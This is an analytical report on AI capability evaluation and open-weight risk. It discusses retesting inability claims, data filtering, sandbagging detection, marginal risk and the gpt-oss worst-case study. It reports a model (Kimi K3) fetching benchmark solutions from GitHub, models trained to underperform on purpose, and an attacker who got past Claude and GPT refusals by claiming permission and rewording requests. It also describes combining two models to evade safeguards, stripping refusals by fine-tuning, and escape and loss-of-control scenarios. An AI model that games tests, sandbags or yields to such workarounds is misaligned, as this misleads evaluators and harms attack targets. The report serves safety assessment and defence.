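The last column takes the least work to fill in, so A should start there. Rival scores are sometimes wrong. In one misconfigured test, Kimi K3 accessed a benchmark's solutions on GitHub. In *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, Paganini relays advice to deny network access by default and to read the command history and network traffic as well as the score. If B's 31 fell to 5 under those conditions, A should treat B's model as having failed. On the earlier invented numbers, that would put the chance of a hidden ability in A's model at 1.5%, below the 5% A started from.

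### How large a difference training data can make

If B's score holds up, A will probably say its model is weaker because A left attack material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without the cuts for comparison. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

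The cuts therefore lowered the score by 9.5 points, but the released model still scored almost 48 points higher than its predecessor. Percentages close to 100 understate differences, so odds are a fairer measure. The uncut version had 9.5 successes for every failure, the released version 4.3, and K3 0.5. In log odds, the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the improvement.

Most of the improvement survived the cuts, probably because exploiting software is so close to ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more post-training across hundreds of domains, so the cuts can hardly have affected what K3 already knew about security. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) collects independent results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that fit this account. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro,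 scores rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, and from 58% to 95% on the security test CyberGym-E2E. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they rose only from 47% to 52%. The model had become much better at finishing long tasks, and its hacking seems to have improved along with the rest. AISI later found that the released version, even with the cuts, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges.

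A can use these figures to check its own excuse. Moonshot's cuts divided the odds of success by about 2.2. B's odds on the 50 tasks are 31 to 19. Dividing those odds by 2.2 gives a success rate of 42%, so if A's model differed from B's only by cuts like Moonshot's, it should have solved about 21 tasks, which is above A's threshold of 20. Its score of 4 needs some further explanation. The estimate is rough, because it comes from one company's private test and Moonshot may have cut more or less than A did. But A would still have to show that its data choices mattered far more than Moonshot's.

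A real difference can come from persistence rather than knowledge. When Irregular tested Kimi K3, it judged that the model trailed the best closed models more in sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks than in basic security knowledge. A model that stops late in a simulated attack could lack either. TechInformed points out that the later steps of "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack, need both longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A can separate the two by restarting its model where it stalled, with the earlier work already done. If the model then succeeds, it had the knowledge for that step.

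### Filtering before the model learns

Filtering the text used in pretraining, a model's initial training, is more thorough than leaving material out of later stages. The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document containing at least two of 6,178 terms typical of biology with possible uses in weapons. The strong filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to identify and keep harmless flagged documents, which reduced the share discarded from 9% to 5%.

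O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a raw score can overstate what a model knows. The team dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. Filtering therefore removed about half of the unfiltered model's margin over random guessing. In a harder version, where the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, though filtering hardly changed their general knowledge.

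O'Brien and colleagues also had to rule out weak elicitation. The filter might have removed many multiple-choice exercises along with the biology, leaving the filtered model with little practice at the format. So they trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 general multiple-choice documents. The unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Both gained about 2 points and the gap stayed just under 10, as we would expect if the models really differed in knowledge.

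Next they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the training better than the alternatives in all but one comparison, though O'Brien has since written that their performance can improve with it. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing power wouldn't stop an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good data is more likely to be the bottleneck, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

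Developers may be able to make filtered knowledge even harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the pretraining data and also trained the model to predict such text badly. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one as after filtering alone. Both experiments used models far smaller than A's, and neither tested whether a model could carry out a long task.

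Filtering also has a mixed record outside these experiments. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite work in which one version of filtering failed on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They suspect that the details of the method matter a great deal, and they leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, because it overlaps so much with defensive security. Small amounts of data that slip through a filter also matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that researchers drew basic French out of GPT-2, an early language model, although its English training documents contained only scattered bits of French. A developer that filters its training data therefore still has to test the resulting model.

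### Restoring what the model does not know

An attacker can often supply a model's missing knowledge by putting a document in the prompt, which is faster than fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but none of the defenses withstood fine-tuning and documents together.

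A's claim concerns attackers who have the internet, so A should run the retest with manuals and public vulnerability reports available, though not the solutions to the tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that online retrieval can give a model abilities that its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues themselves object that a person who can find a document could read it without the model's help. This is a fair point about a model that only answers questions, but it is much weaker for A's 50 tasks, where the model would have to read a controller's manual, find a flaw and write the code to exploit it.

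A should also ask when the knowledge was removed. Unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, often only suppresses it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lists studies that recovered suppressed knowledge by fine-tuning on harmful text, fine-tuning on unrelated harmless tasks, or rephrasing the question. If A used unlearning, the low score is weak evidence that its model lacks the skill, and A should treat the skill as latent until a retest with fine-tuning fails to recover it.

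These results help A judge whether training restored an ability or taught it. If the ability returns after a few dozen examples, the model already had it, but if it takes hundreds of millions of tokens, the model mostly lacked it and learned it from the training. The distinction is unclear across a wide range between these amounts, so A should always report how much training a score required.

### The retest, step by step

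A should change one thing at a time, starting with changes that don't alter the model itself. If A changed everything at once and the score rose, it would learn that its first test was bad but not why, and would probably repeat the mistake on its next model.

The first step is to run A's model with B's tools and prompts. A better scaffold once raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software-repair tasks by 29 points, though the benefit seems to have shrunk since late 2024. In October 2026, Moonshot and Artificial Analysis separately tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got 65.7% and 67%, so two competent testers can now get very similar scores. If the score of A's model rises sharply at this step, A's first set-up was probably poor by current standards.

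The second step is to match B's token budget and number of attempts. The gain depends on how long the tasks are. Only one of AISI's six longest narrow tasks took GPT-5.5 more than 2.5 million tokens. Extra attempts help most when success is possible but rare.

In the third step, A uses a version of its model without refusals, which it can make itself. This can add nothing to the score, or it can account for the whole score if the model refuses as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did in SaferAI's tests. If A's model passes only at this step, the inability claim is false. A might still be able to argue that its safeguards are good enough, but that would be a different safety case.

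The fourth step is to fine-tune the model on related tasks, keeping the 50 test tasks out of the training data. The effect can vary widely. Practice at the multiple-choice format added 2 points in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, while Moonshot's much larger round of post-training added 48 points to K3's score for exploiting software, even with the attack material removed. A should aim for training closer to the O'Brien experiment, since training on Moonshot's scale amounts to building a new model. To check whether the training is teaching the skill, A can give the same training to one of its older models that it is confident lacks the ability. If the older model improves just as much, the gain is little evidence of what A's current model could already do.

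These measurements come from different models and tests, so A can't add them up to predict its own result. In an invented retest, A's model rises from 4 tasks to 6 with B's tools and to 8 with B's budget, stays at 8 without refusals, and reaches 9 after fine-tuning. Elicitation then accounts for 5 of the 27 tasks in the gap, and the other 22 probably reflect a real difference. A's model fails the retest because it is still well below 20, but A should now publish 9 as its score instead of 4.

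### If the model is holding back

A model that underperforms deliberately may fail in B's set-up as it did in A's, because better tools don't help if it is trying to fail. Training is a stronger test because it rewards success, whatever the model's reasons for failing. To study how well this works, researchers make models that hide an ability they are known to have and see whether testers can recover it.

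In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a hidden ability in full. Where testers had no demonstrations and could only grade answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could be missing if a model were better at the task than the people demonstrating it. In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues built models whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning did. O'Brien and colleagues cite both studies among several that found fine-tuning on a few examples especially efficient at bringing out latent abilities.

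Later in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which one team prepared five models, some of them made to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, while prompting was unreliable. But training sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been made to underperform.

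Fine-tuning is therefore a good way for A to find a hidden ability, but a poor way to learn why it was hidden. A can judge its claim without knowing why, because the claim is false if the ability is there, whether the model was hiding it or A's testers missed it. The cause matters for what A does next. If a few examples raise the score from 4 to 25 after better tools and larger budgets changed nothing, A has to doubt its scores on every other dangerous skill that it tested without fine-tuning.

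All of this evidence comes from models that people had made to underperform. A model that learned to underperform during its ordinary training might respond differently, and a more capable one might be able to resist the training itself. A failed retest should therefore lower A's estimate, but not to zero.

### From 12% to 3%

Suppose a model that has the ability would fail A's retest 20% of the time, and one that lacks it would fail 95% of the time. The remaining 5% covers cases where the training teaches the skill or the answers leak. Both numbers are invented, like the earlier inputs.

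Of the 1,000 developers in the earlier example, 325 saw a comparable rival succeed, and 40 of those had a model with the hidden ability. Of those 40 models, 8 fail the retest, as do 271 of the 285 that lack the ability. The probability that a model that fails the retest has the ability is therefore 8 / 279, or about 3%. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21, which takes the odds of A from about 1 to 7 down to 1 to 34.

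A now puts the chance that its model has a hidden ability below the 5% it estimated before B's success. This is reasonable, because A has since tested its model much harder. If A's safety case allows a 10% chance, A can reaffirm its claim.

A weaker retest would leave more doubt:

| Retest (all figures invented) | Chance of missing a real ability | Probability left after a failed retest |
|---|---|---|
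| A's original test, repeated | 95% | 12% |
| B's tools and prompts only | 60% | 8% |
| Also B's budget, and no refusals | 40% | 6% |
| All four steps | 20% | 3% |

Repeating the original test is of little use, because any ability it could find would very likely have shown up the first time. For the same reason, the 20% has to be the chance of missing an ability that the first test already missed. Such abilities are harder to find, so A will underestimate this chance if it bases the figure on how often its methods find abilities in general.

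A could estimate the miss rate by having its evaluators run the retest on models whose hidden abilities are known only to someone else. If they caught 8 of 10, the observed rate would be 20%, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 56%. At 56%, a failed retest would leave A at 8%, still under its limit.

A model that solves 19 tasks and one that solves 9 both fail the retest, but the first is far more likely to have an ability that slightly better elicitation would reveal. A should therefore decide before the retest which scores count as a clear failure, and treat any score between its trigger of 12 and its threshold of 20 as unresolved.

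### When to withdraw the claim

Retesting makes sense only while the result could restore the claim. If A's model passes, the probability that it has the ability is about 69% on the same numbers, because 32 models with the ability pass and so do 14 without it. A should then withdraw the claim and add the safeguards it has promised. It may go on testing to learn more about the ability, but it shouldn't delay the withdrawal while it looks for a version of the test that the model fails.

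A should also withdraw the claim if the best retest it can run is too weak. To bring the 12% below the 10% limit, the retest has to catch at least a quarter of the abilities that the first test missed. It may not catch even that many if A can't make a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or has no suitable tasks for fine-tuning. With a 1% limit, the retest could miss only about 7% of those abilities.

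Poor early testing can have the same effect. A developer that should have started from an estimate of 20% should be at 40% after B's success. If its own model then fails a retest as good as A's, the estimate falls only to 12%. If the developer's limit is 10%, it needs stronger evidence than A did before it relies on the claim.

A retest also can't support the claim if a real attack with B's model, like the break-in at a water utility imagined earlier, shows that the 50 tasks were the wrong ones. In that case, A has to withdraw the claim until it has better tests.

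The cause of a low score matters least for an open-weight model. If the model passes after a modest amount of fine-tuning, its developer can no longer claim that the release is safe because the model lacks the skill. The fine-tuning may have taught a skill that the released model doesn't have, but anyone who downloads the model can do the same training.

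## How much an inability claim is worth once others have the capability

Developer A's model failed its retest, so A now puts the chance that the model has a hidden industrial-control ability at about 3%. Suppose the model does lack the ability, but developer B has published the weights of a model that has it. A's claim is then true, but its model's inability may no longer protect many people.

How much the inability still protects against harm depends on whether A wants to reduce absolute or marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk of harm, whichever developers' models contribute to it, while marginal risk is what A's model adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes four baselines: human performance on the same tasks, the state of the world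 at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with the models of 2023 and almost none compared with last month's open-weight release, so a claim of "low marginal risk" means little until the developer names the baseline.

The argument for using a competitor's model as the baseline is that only harm that would not otherwise occur should count against a release. If an attacker whom A turns away downloads B's model and does the same damage, A's caution has not prevented any harm. It has also made A's model less useful to legitimate users, including the people who defend industrial systems. Without any baseline, A would have to count against its model even the harm a user could already do with a search engine. Marginal risk is also easier to measure. As Williams and colleagues point out, catastrophes are rare and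 depend heavily on context, so their absolute probability is very uncertain, but two models can still be compared.

### Six steps for measuring added harm

The usual reference for this approach in AI is Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They wanted to know how much open-weight models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework, adapted from computer security, has six steps, which A could apply to its own claim as follows:

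1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed. A's attacker is a technical person with no security training who targets industrial control software.
2. Establish the existing risk. A would estimate how often such people succeed today without its model.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal. For A these include network monitoring and the separation of control systems from office computers.
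4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given that risk and those defenses. B's model belongs in this comparison because attackers can already use it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. That did not make the six studies wrong, but none could show on its own that open models had increased the risk to society.

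They also worked through two cases themselves. For automated vulnerability detection, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had long had other tools, defenders could use the same tools first, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models. For sexualized images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable, even though Photoshop had existed for decades and one Telegram bot had already generated over 100,000 such images. With open image models, people could make a version tuned to a particular victim, share it with non-experts and run it on a laptop.

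The ability to make the images already existed elsewhere, but the new models still caused a great deal of additional harm because they were easier to use. So B's model makes A's claim less valuable only to the extent that the people who would have misused A's model can get similar results from B's.

The low rating for vulnerability detection relied on Kapoor and colleagues' stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. These assumptions are much less secure now. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The 2024 rating can't be assumed to hold for 2026 models, though the steps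 that produced it still apply.

Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, and it covers only known kinds of misuse. The evidence it requires is still scarce. In 2026, Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much counterfactual risk (harm that would not otherwise happen) open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

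### Is the debate over Mythos moot?

Uren (2026) made the argument more bluntly in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on the security site Lawfare in June 2026. The article responded to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Uren argued that strong guardrails and export bans on the best closed models would achieve little, because freely available models were already very useful for hacking and were improving quickly. In his view, governments should instead prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and concentrate on securing their own and companies' systems.

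Uren's main example was a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS Research obtained his working files, which showed that he often gave only vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest. He told the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren thought the man could easily do the same now with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally.

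That is plausible, but Uren did not report testing it. The example also concerns what he calls "workaday hacking", whereas the debate over Mythos was about building sophisticated exploits without help. No open-weight model could match Mythos at that in June. The strongest was probably GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated level with the older Opus 4.6. Uren accepted that open-weight models could not yet run a whole attack campaign unaided.

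He was therefore right about routine break-ins but spoke too soon about Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did match Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. If open-weight models trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured, withholding a new ability gives defenders about that long to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model that has it. Even Z.ai, which publishes its weights, planned to hold back those of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios.

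Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, went further than Uren. In a post he quotes in his October article, he argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the original Mythos and that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights were released. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". A wave of disclosures of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which people called Black October, followed the post. Lambert still largely stood by what he had written, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

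If he was right the first time, A's inability claim was worth little even before B released anything, because the ability does less damage than people feared. But a month is a short time to see the effects of a new hacking tool, and victims may not know which model an attacker used. The October disclosures are also hard to interpret, since many of them are of flaws that defenders found and are now repairing. GLM-5.3 may not have been a fair test either, since the lag Barry measured would make it about as capable as closed models a little older than Mythos Preview.

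### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much the value of A's claim can change. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on industrial control systems, and in 300 of them they would use A's model if it could help. An attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time without AI, 2% with A's model if it had the ability, and 1.8% with B's.

Before B's model exists, A's inability prevents 300 × (2% − 0.5%) = 4.5 successful attacks a year. Once B's weights are public and everyone can switch to them, the 300 attempts would succeed at 1.8% anyway, so A's inability prevents only 300 × (2% − 1.8%) = 0.6. If only 60% of attackers can switch, it prevents

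180 × (2% − 1.8%) + 120 × (2% − 0.5%) = 0.36 + 1.8, or about 2.2.

The total number of successful attacks changes in the opposite direction:

| Situation (all figures invented) | Successes a year if A's model lacks the ability | Successes if it has the ability | Attacks prevented by A's inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival model | 5.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| B's model public, 60% can use it | 12.8 | 15.0 | 2.2 |
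| B's model public, all can use it | 18.0 | 18.6 | 0.6 |

In the middle row, 600 attempts succeed at a rate of 1.8% and 400 at 0.5%, for a total of 12.8 successful attacks. A's claim is worth about half of what it was, while successful attacks have more than doubled without any help from A. If A reported only its marginal risk, it could truthfully say that its model had become less of a concern. But a water company would care far more about the rise from 5 successful attacks to 12.8, which is a reason for better defenses whatever A decides about its own model.

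The calculation assumes that the 300 attackers who would choose A's model can switch as easily as everyone else. They may well be less able to, since people who know how to run an open-weight model have less reason to use A's. If only 30% of them could switch, A's inability would prevent 3.3 attacks. The calculation also fixes the number of attempts at 1,000, although more people may try if the method is easier.

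Preventing even a few attacks may matter, because marginal risk can be a small fraction of the total and still be intolerable. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues allowed less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with 1,000 deaths. If each successful attack were that deadly, even 0.6 a year would exceed the limit millions of times over.

A can also estimate the expected harm from being wrong by multiplying the chance that its model has the ability by the number of attacks the model would then add. Before B's release, this was 5% × 4.5, or 0.23 attacks a year. Just after it, with 60% able to switch, it was 12% × 2.2, or 0.26. B's release had halved the value of a true claim but more than doubled the chance that the claim was false, so A had slightly more reason to worry. The retest lowered the figure to 0.06. If A had considered only what attackers could now download,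 it might have skipped that retest.

The marginal view can also leave most of the harm attributed to no developer. In the bottom row, the two models together would account for 13.6 successful attacks beyond the original 5, but A could attribute only 0.6 of them to its own model. B could make a similar argument if its users could easily switch to A's. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the illness. Some courts would still hold all five liable, because none would be if liability depended only on what would have happened without each one.

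### Whether attackers would switch

Most of the drop from 4.5 to 0.6 in the example comes from assuming that attackers will use B's model instead. GovAI's brief gives three conditions under which a developer can lower its safeguards to a competitor's level without changing misuse risk, assuming the two models are equally capable. Attackers must know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues rate the first two conditions "questionable" and the third "unlikely". The same conditions apply to a developer that wants to put less weight on its model's inability.

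**Awareness.** An attacker may not know that another model can help, since its dangerous abilities may not be public, and may choose a better-known but less capable model instead. The man in Addis Ababa used products from two of the best-known AI companies. That is only weak evidence that he didn't know of other models, because the ones he used were giving him what he asked for and he had no need to look further. News coverage soon makes attackers more likely to know which models can help, and by the time A's evaluation team learns of B's result, many attackers have probably learned of it too.

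Williams and colleagues expect switching models to be easy in most cases, but note that moving from a closed model to an open one can be relatively difficult. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so at first mainly well-resourced groups can misuse them fully. However, one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run. The safety organization Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in how people judge the risk of open weights. On this point, though, Z.ai's staff endorse an argument that makes the company's own models look more dangerous.

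Running costs are unlikely to stop many people from using open-weight models, since GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as its closed rivals, according to Axios, and other companies host open-weight models for customers who don't own the hardware. A bigger obstacle may be that attackers have already built their attacks around one tool. Uren writes that when police took down Rhadamanthys, a program criminals used to steal passwords and other data, in November 2025, alternatives were available, but the security company Proofpoint found that criminals still had to put time and effort into rebuilding their attacks around them. This seems to delay attackers more than stop them, since several other criminal services that police took down were back within three to six months.

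For some attackers, the open-weight model is the better choice even if it is weaker, because no company can monitor a private copy or cut off its user. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects that models criminals can run privately will transform much of the criminal economy, because they can help with many stages of an attack. Attackers who prefer a private copy would not have used A's model, so its inability never protected anyone from them, though they add to the absolute risk.

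Equal test scores can also make B's model look like a better substitute than it is. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an earlier post on Lambert's site, argues that open-weight models keep up with closed ones better on key benchmarks than at working reliably as agents in varied situations. DeepSeek V4-Pro's results in AISI's tests fit this pattern. If B's real success rate were 1.2% instead of the 1.8% its benchmarks implied, then even if everyone could switch to B, A's inability would prevent 2.4 attacks, four times as many as in the original example.

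### Using two models together

An attacker can use B's model together with A's, whereas the substitution argument treats it only as a replacement. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that using two models together can achieve much more than using either alone. The tasks it studied combine difficult but innocent work with easy but harmful work. A capable, well-guarded model will do the difficult part because nothing about it looks wrong, and a weaker model with poor safeguards can do the rest. The attacker doesn't have to break through the capable model's safeguards, and that model never produces anything harmful.

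On one task, writing working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and the open-weight Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Opus. The questions were synthetic and another AI model graded the answers, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the increase. Success rates generally rose as either model got stronger. The models are very old now, but dividing a task between two models doesn't depend on anything peculiar to them.

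In these experiments, the capable model failed alone mostly because it refused, so the results bear most directly on safeguards, but they also matter for inability claims. A's model may be unable to attack industrial software and still be excellent at understanding unfamiliar code or keeping a long project organized. If B's model has the attack skill but loses track of long plans, as some open-weight models have in tests, A's model could keep the attack organized. A's 50 tasks would not reveal this, because A's testers run the model alone. Jones and colleagues recommend testing combinations of models and continuing after release, since any new model might make an older one more dangerous.

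In the worked example, suppose an attacker with both models succeeded 2.6% of the time (another invented figure) if A's model had the ability. If everyone could use B's model, A's inability would prevent 300 × (2.6% − 1.8%) = 2.4 attacks a year instead of 0.6.

Others have since drawn opposite lessons from Jones and colleagues' result. Williams and colleagues cite it as their reason for doubting that attackers gain nothing from a second model, which makes an additional model look more dangerous. OpenAI cited it in 2025 to argue that attackers can already get a lot out of guarded closed models by splitting up their requests, which makes an additional model look less so. Both points can be true, so to find out which matters more in a given case, testers would have to compare B's model alone with B's and A's together on the actual task.

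### Accidents and loss of control

Substitution requires someone who wants to do harm and will look for another way to do it, so it doesn't apply to accidents. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it and wouldn't have gone to a competitor to get it. If B's model has 10 million users and one in a million comes to serious harm each year, it harms 10 people. If A's model has the same flaw and another 10 million users, it harms 10 more, whether or not B's model exists. (These figures are invented too.) Williams and colleagues make the same point about delusions and suicide, and think harms from the way AI reshapes institutions may also grow with the number of risky models in use.

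Accidents can spread through open-weight models in ways that are hard to undo. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when no one intends harm, and that a flaw in one popular model reappears in every product built on it. A company that hosts its own model can fix such a flaw for everyone at once, while an open-weight developer must rely on others to install the new version.

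The substitution argument fits loss of control even less well. Williams and colleagues imagine a risky model with a 1% chance of causing such an event, and observe that a second model like it could double the probability. If the chances are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. Suppose B's model is one of these, and A's would be the other if it could act covertly. A's inability then lowers the total from 1.99% to 1%, a reduction of 0.99 percentage points. Without B's model the reduction would be 1 point, so the claim keeps 99% of its value, compared with 13% in the misuse example with full switching. The claim could even be worth more when other risky models exist, because several escaped models might exchange code or make one another's behavior worse.

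Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights makes it more likely. This is compatible with GovAI's argument, because Tse and colleagues compare an open release with a closed one, while Williams and colleagues ask what happens when another risky model, open or closed, is in use.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) is more optimistic about the risk of AI takeover. It argues that if closed models were aligned and open ones dangerous, the closed models' lead of about six months would give people warning and time to prepare. But this argument depends on the closed models being safe, and the essay also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. So A can't use the argument as a reason to care less about whether its own model can act covertly.

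### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI carried out the fullest public assessment of this kind before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reasoned that testing the model as released would be of little use because attackers could retrain it. They therefore retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

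The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and correct faulty laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, it uses a version of o3 that complied with every request, as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from the public version through jailbreaks or by splitting up a harmful task. For cybersecurity, it compares gpt-oss only with o3, and uses the ordinary version because that version refused less than 1% of the tasks.

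The retrained gpt-oss improved substantially in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, but scored lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It was generally the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests another open-weight model came close to the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. In separate tests with SecureBio, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

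Retraining made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or stopping too early, which training on security puzzles did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. They pointed out that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would struggle to do so unnoticed on a live system.

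"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological risk but would not substantially advance what the best models could do. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be as dangerous as possible with other open-weight models that they had not retrained. An attacker could have retrained those models too, so the comparison overstates the risk that gpt-oss adds, which is a safer mistake for a developer to make than understating it.

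Using the unguarded o3 as the baseline probably caused an error in the other direction. No attacker could download o3, and the public version refused some requests and ran on servers that OpenAI could monitor. If jailbreaking the public version and splitting up tasks recovered only part of o3's ability in biology, the real alternative was weaker than the baseline, and gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. But the conclusion about biology doesn't depend on o3 alone, because the comparison with open-weight models also showed a small difference, and the error in that comparison was on the cautious side.

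OpenAI also used o3 to judge absolute risk. It had already found that o3 was below its "High" level, at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Scoring below o3 on most tests was therefore evidence that gpt-oss was below that level too. OpenAI's newer ChatGPT Agent was a stronger baseline, since OpenAI was already treating it as High in biology. Compared with ChatGPT Agent, gpt-oss would have seemed to add even less, but scoring below it would not have shown that gpt-oss was safe in absolute terms.

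Wallace and colleagues measured the difference between models only by test scores. They acknowledge that a model might also contribute more to risk if it is easier to run or fine-tune, or makes fewer things up. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ a lot in how many people can misuse them. Switching costs create the same problem for A.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes OpenAI's comparison for relying on a changing baseline and on the company's own framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar capability without publishing comparable evaluations. These releases raised the baseline for the next developer, although nobody outside the two companies knew how dangerous the new models could become with retraining.

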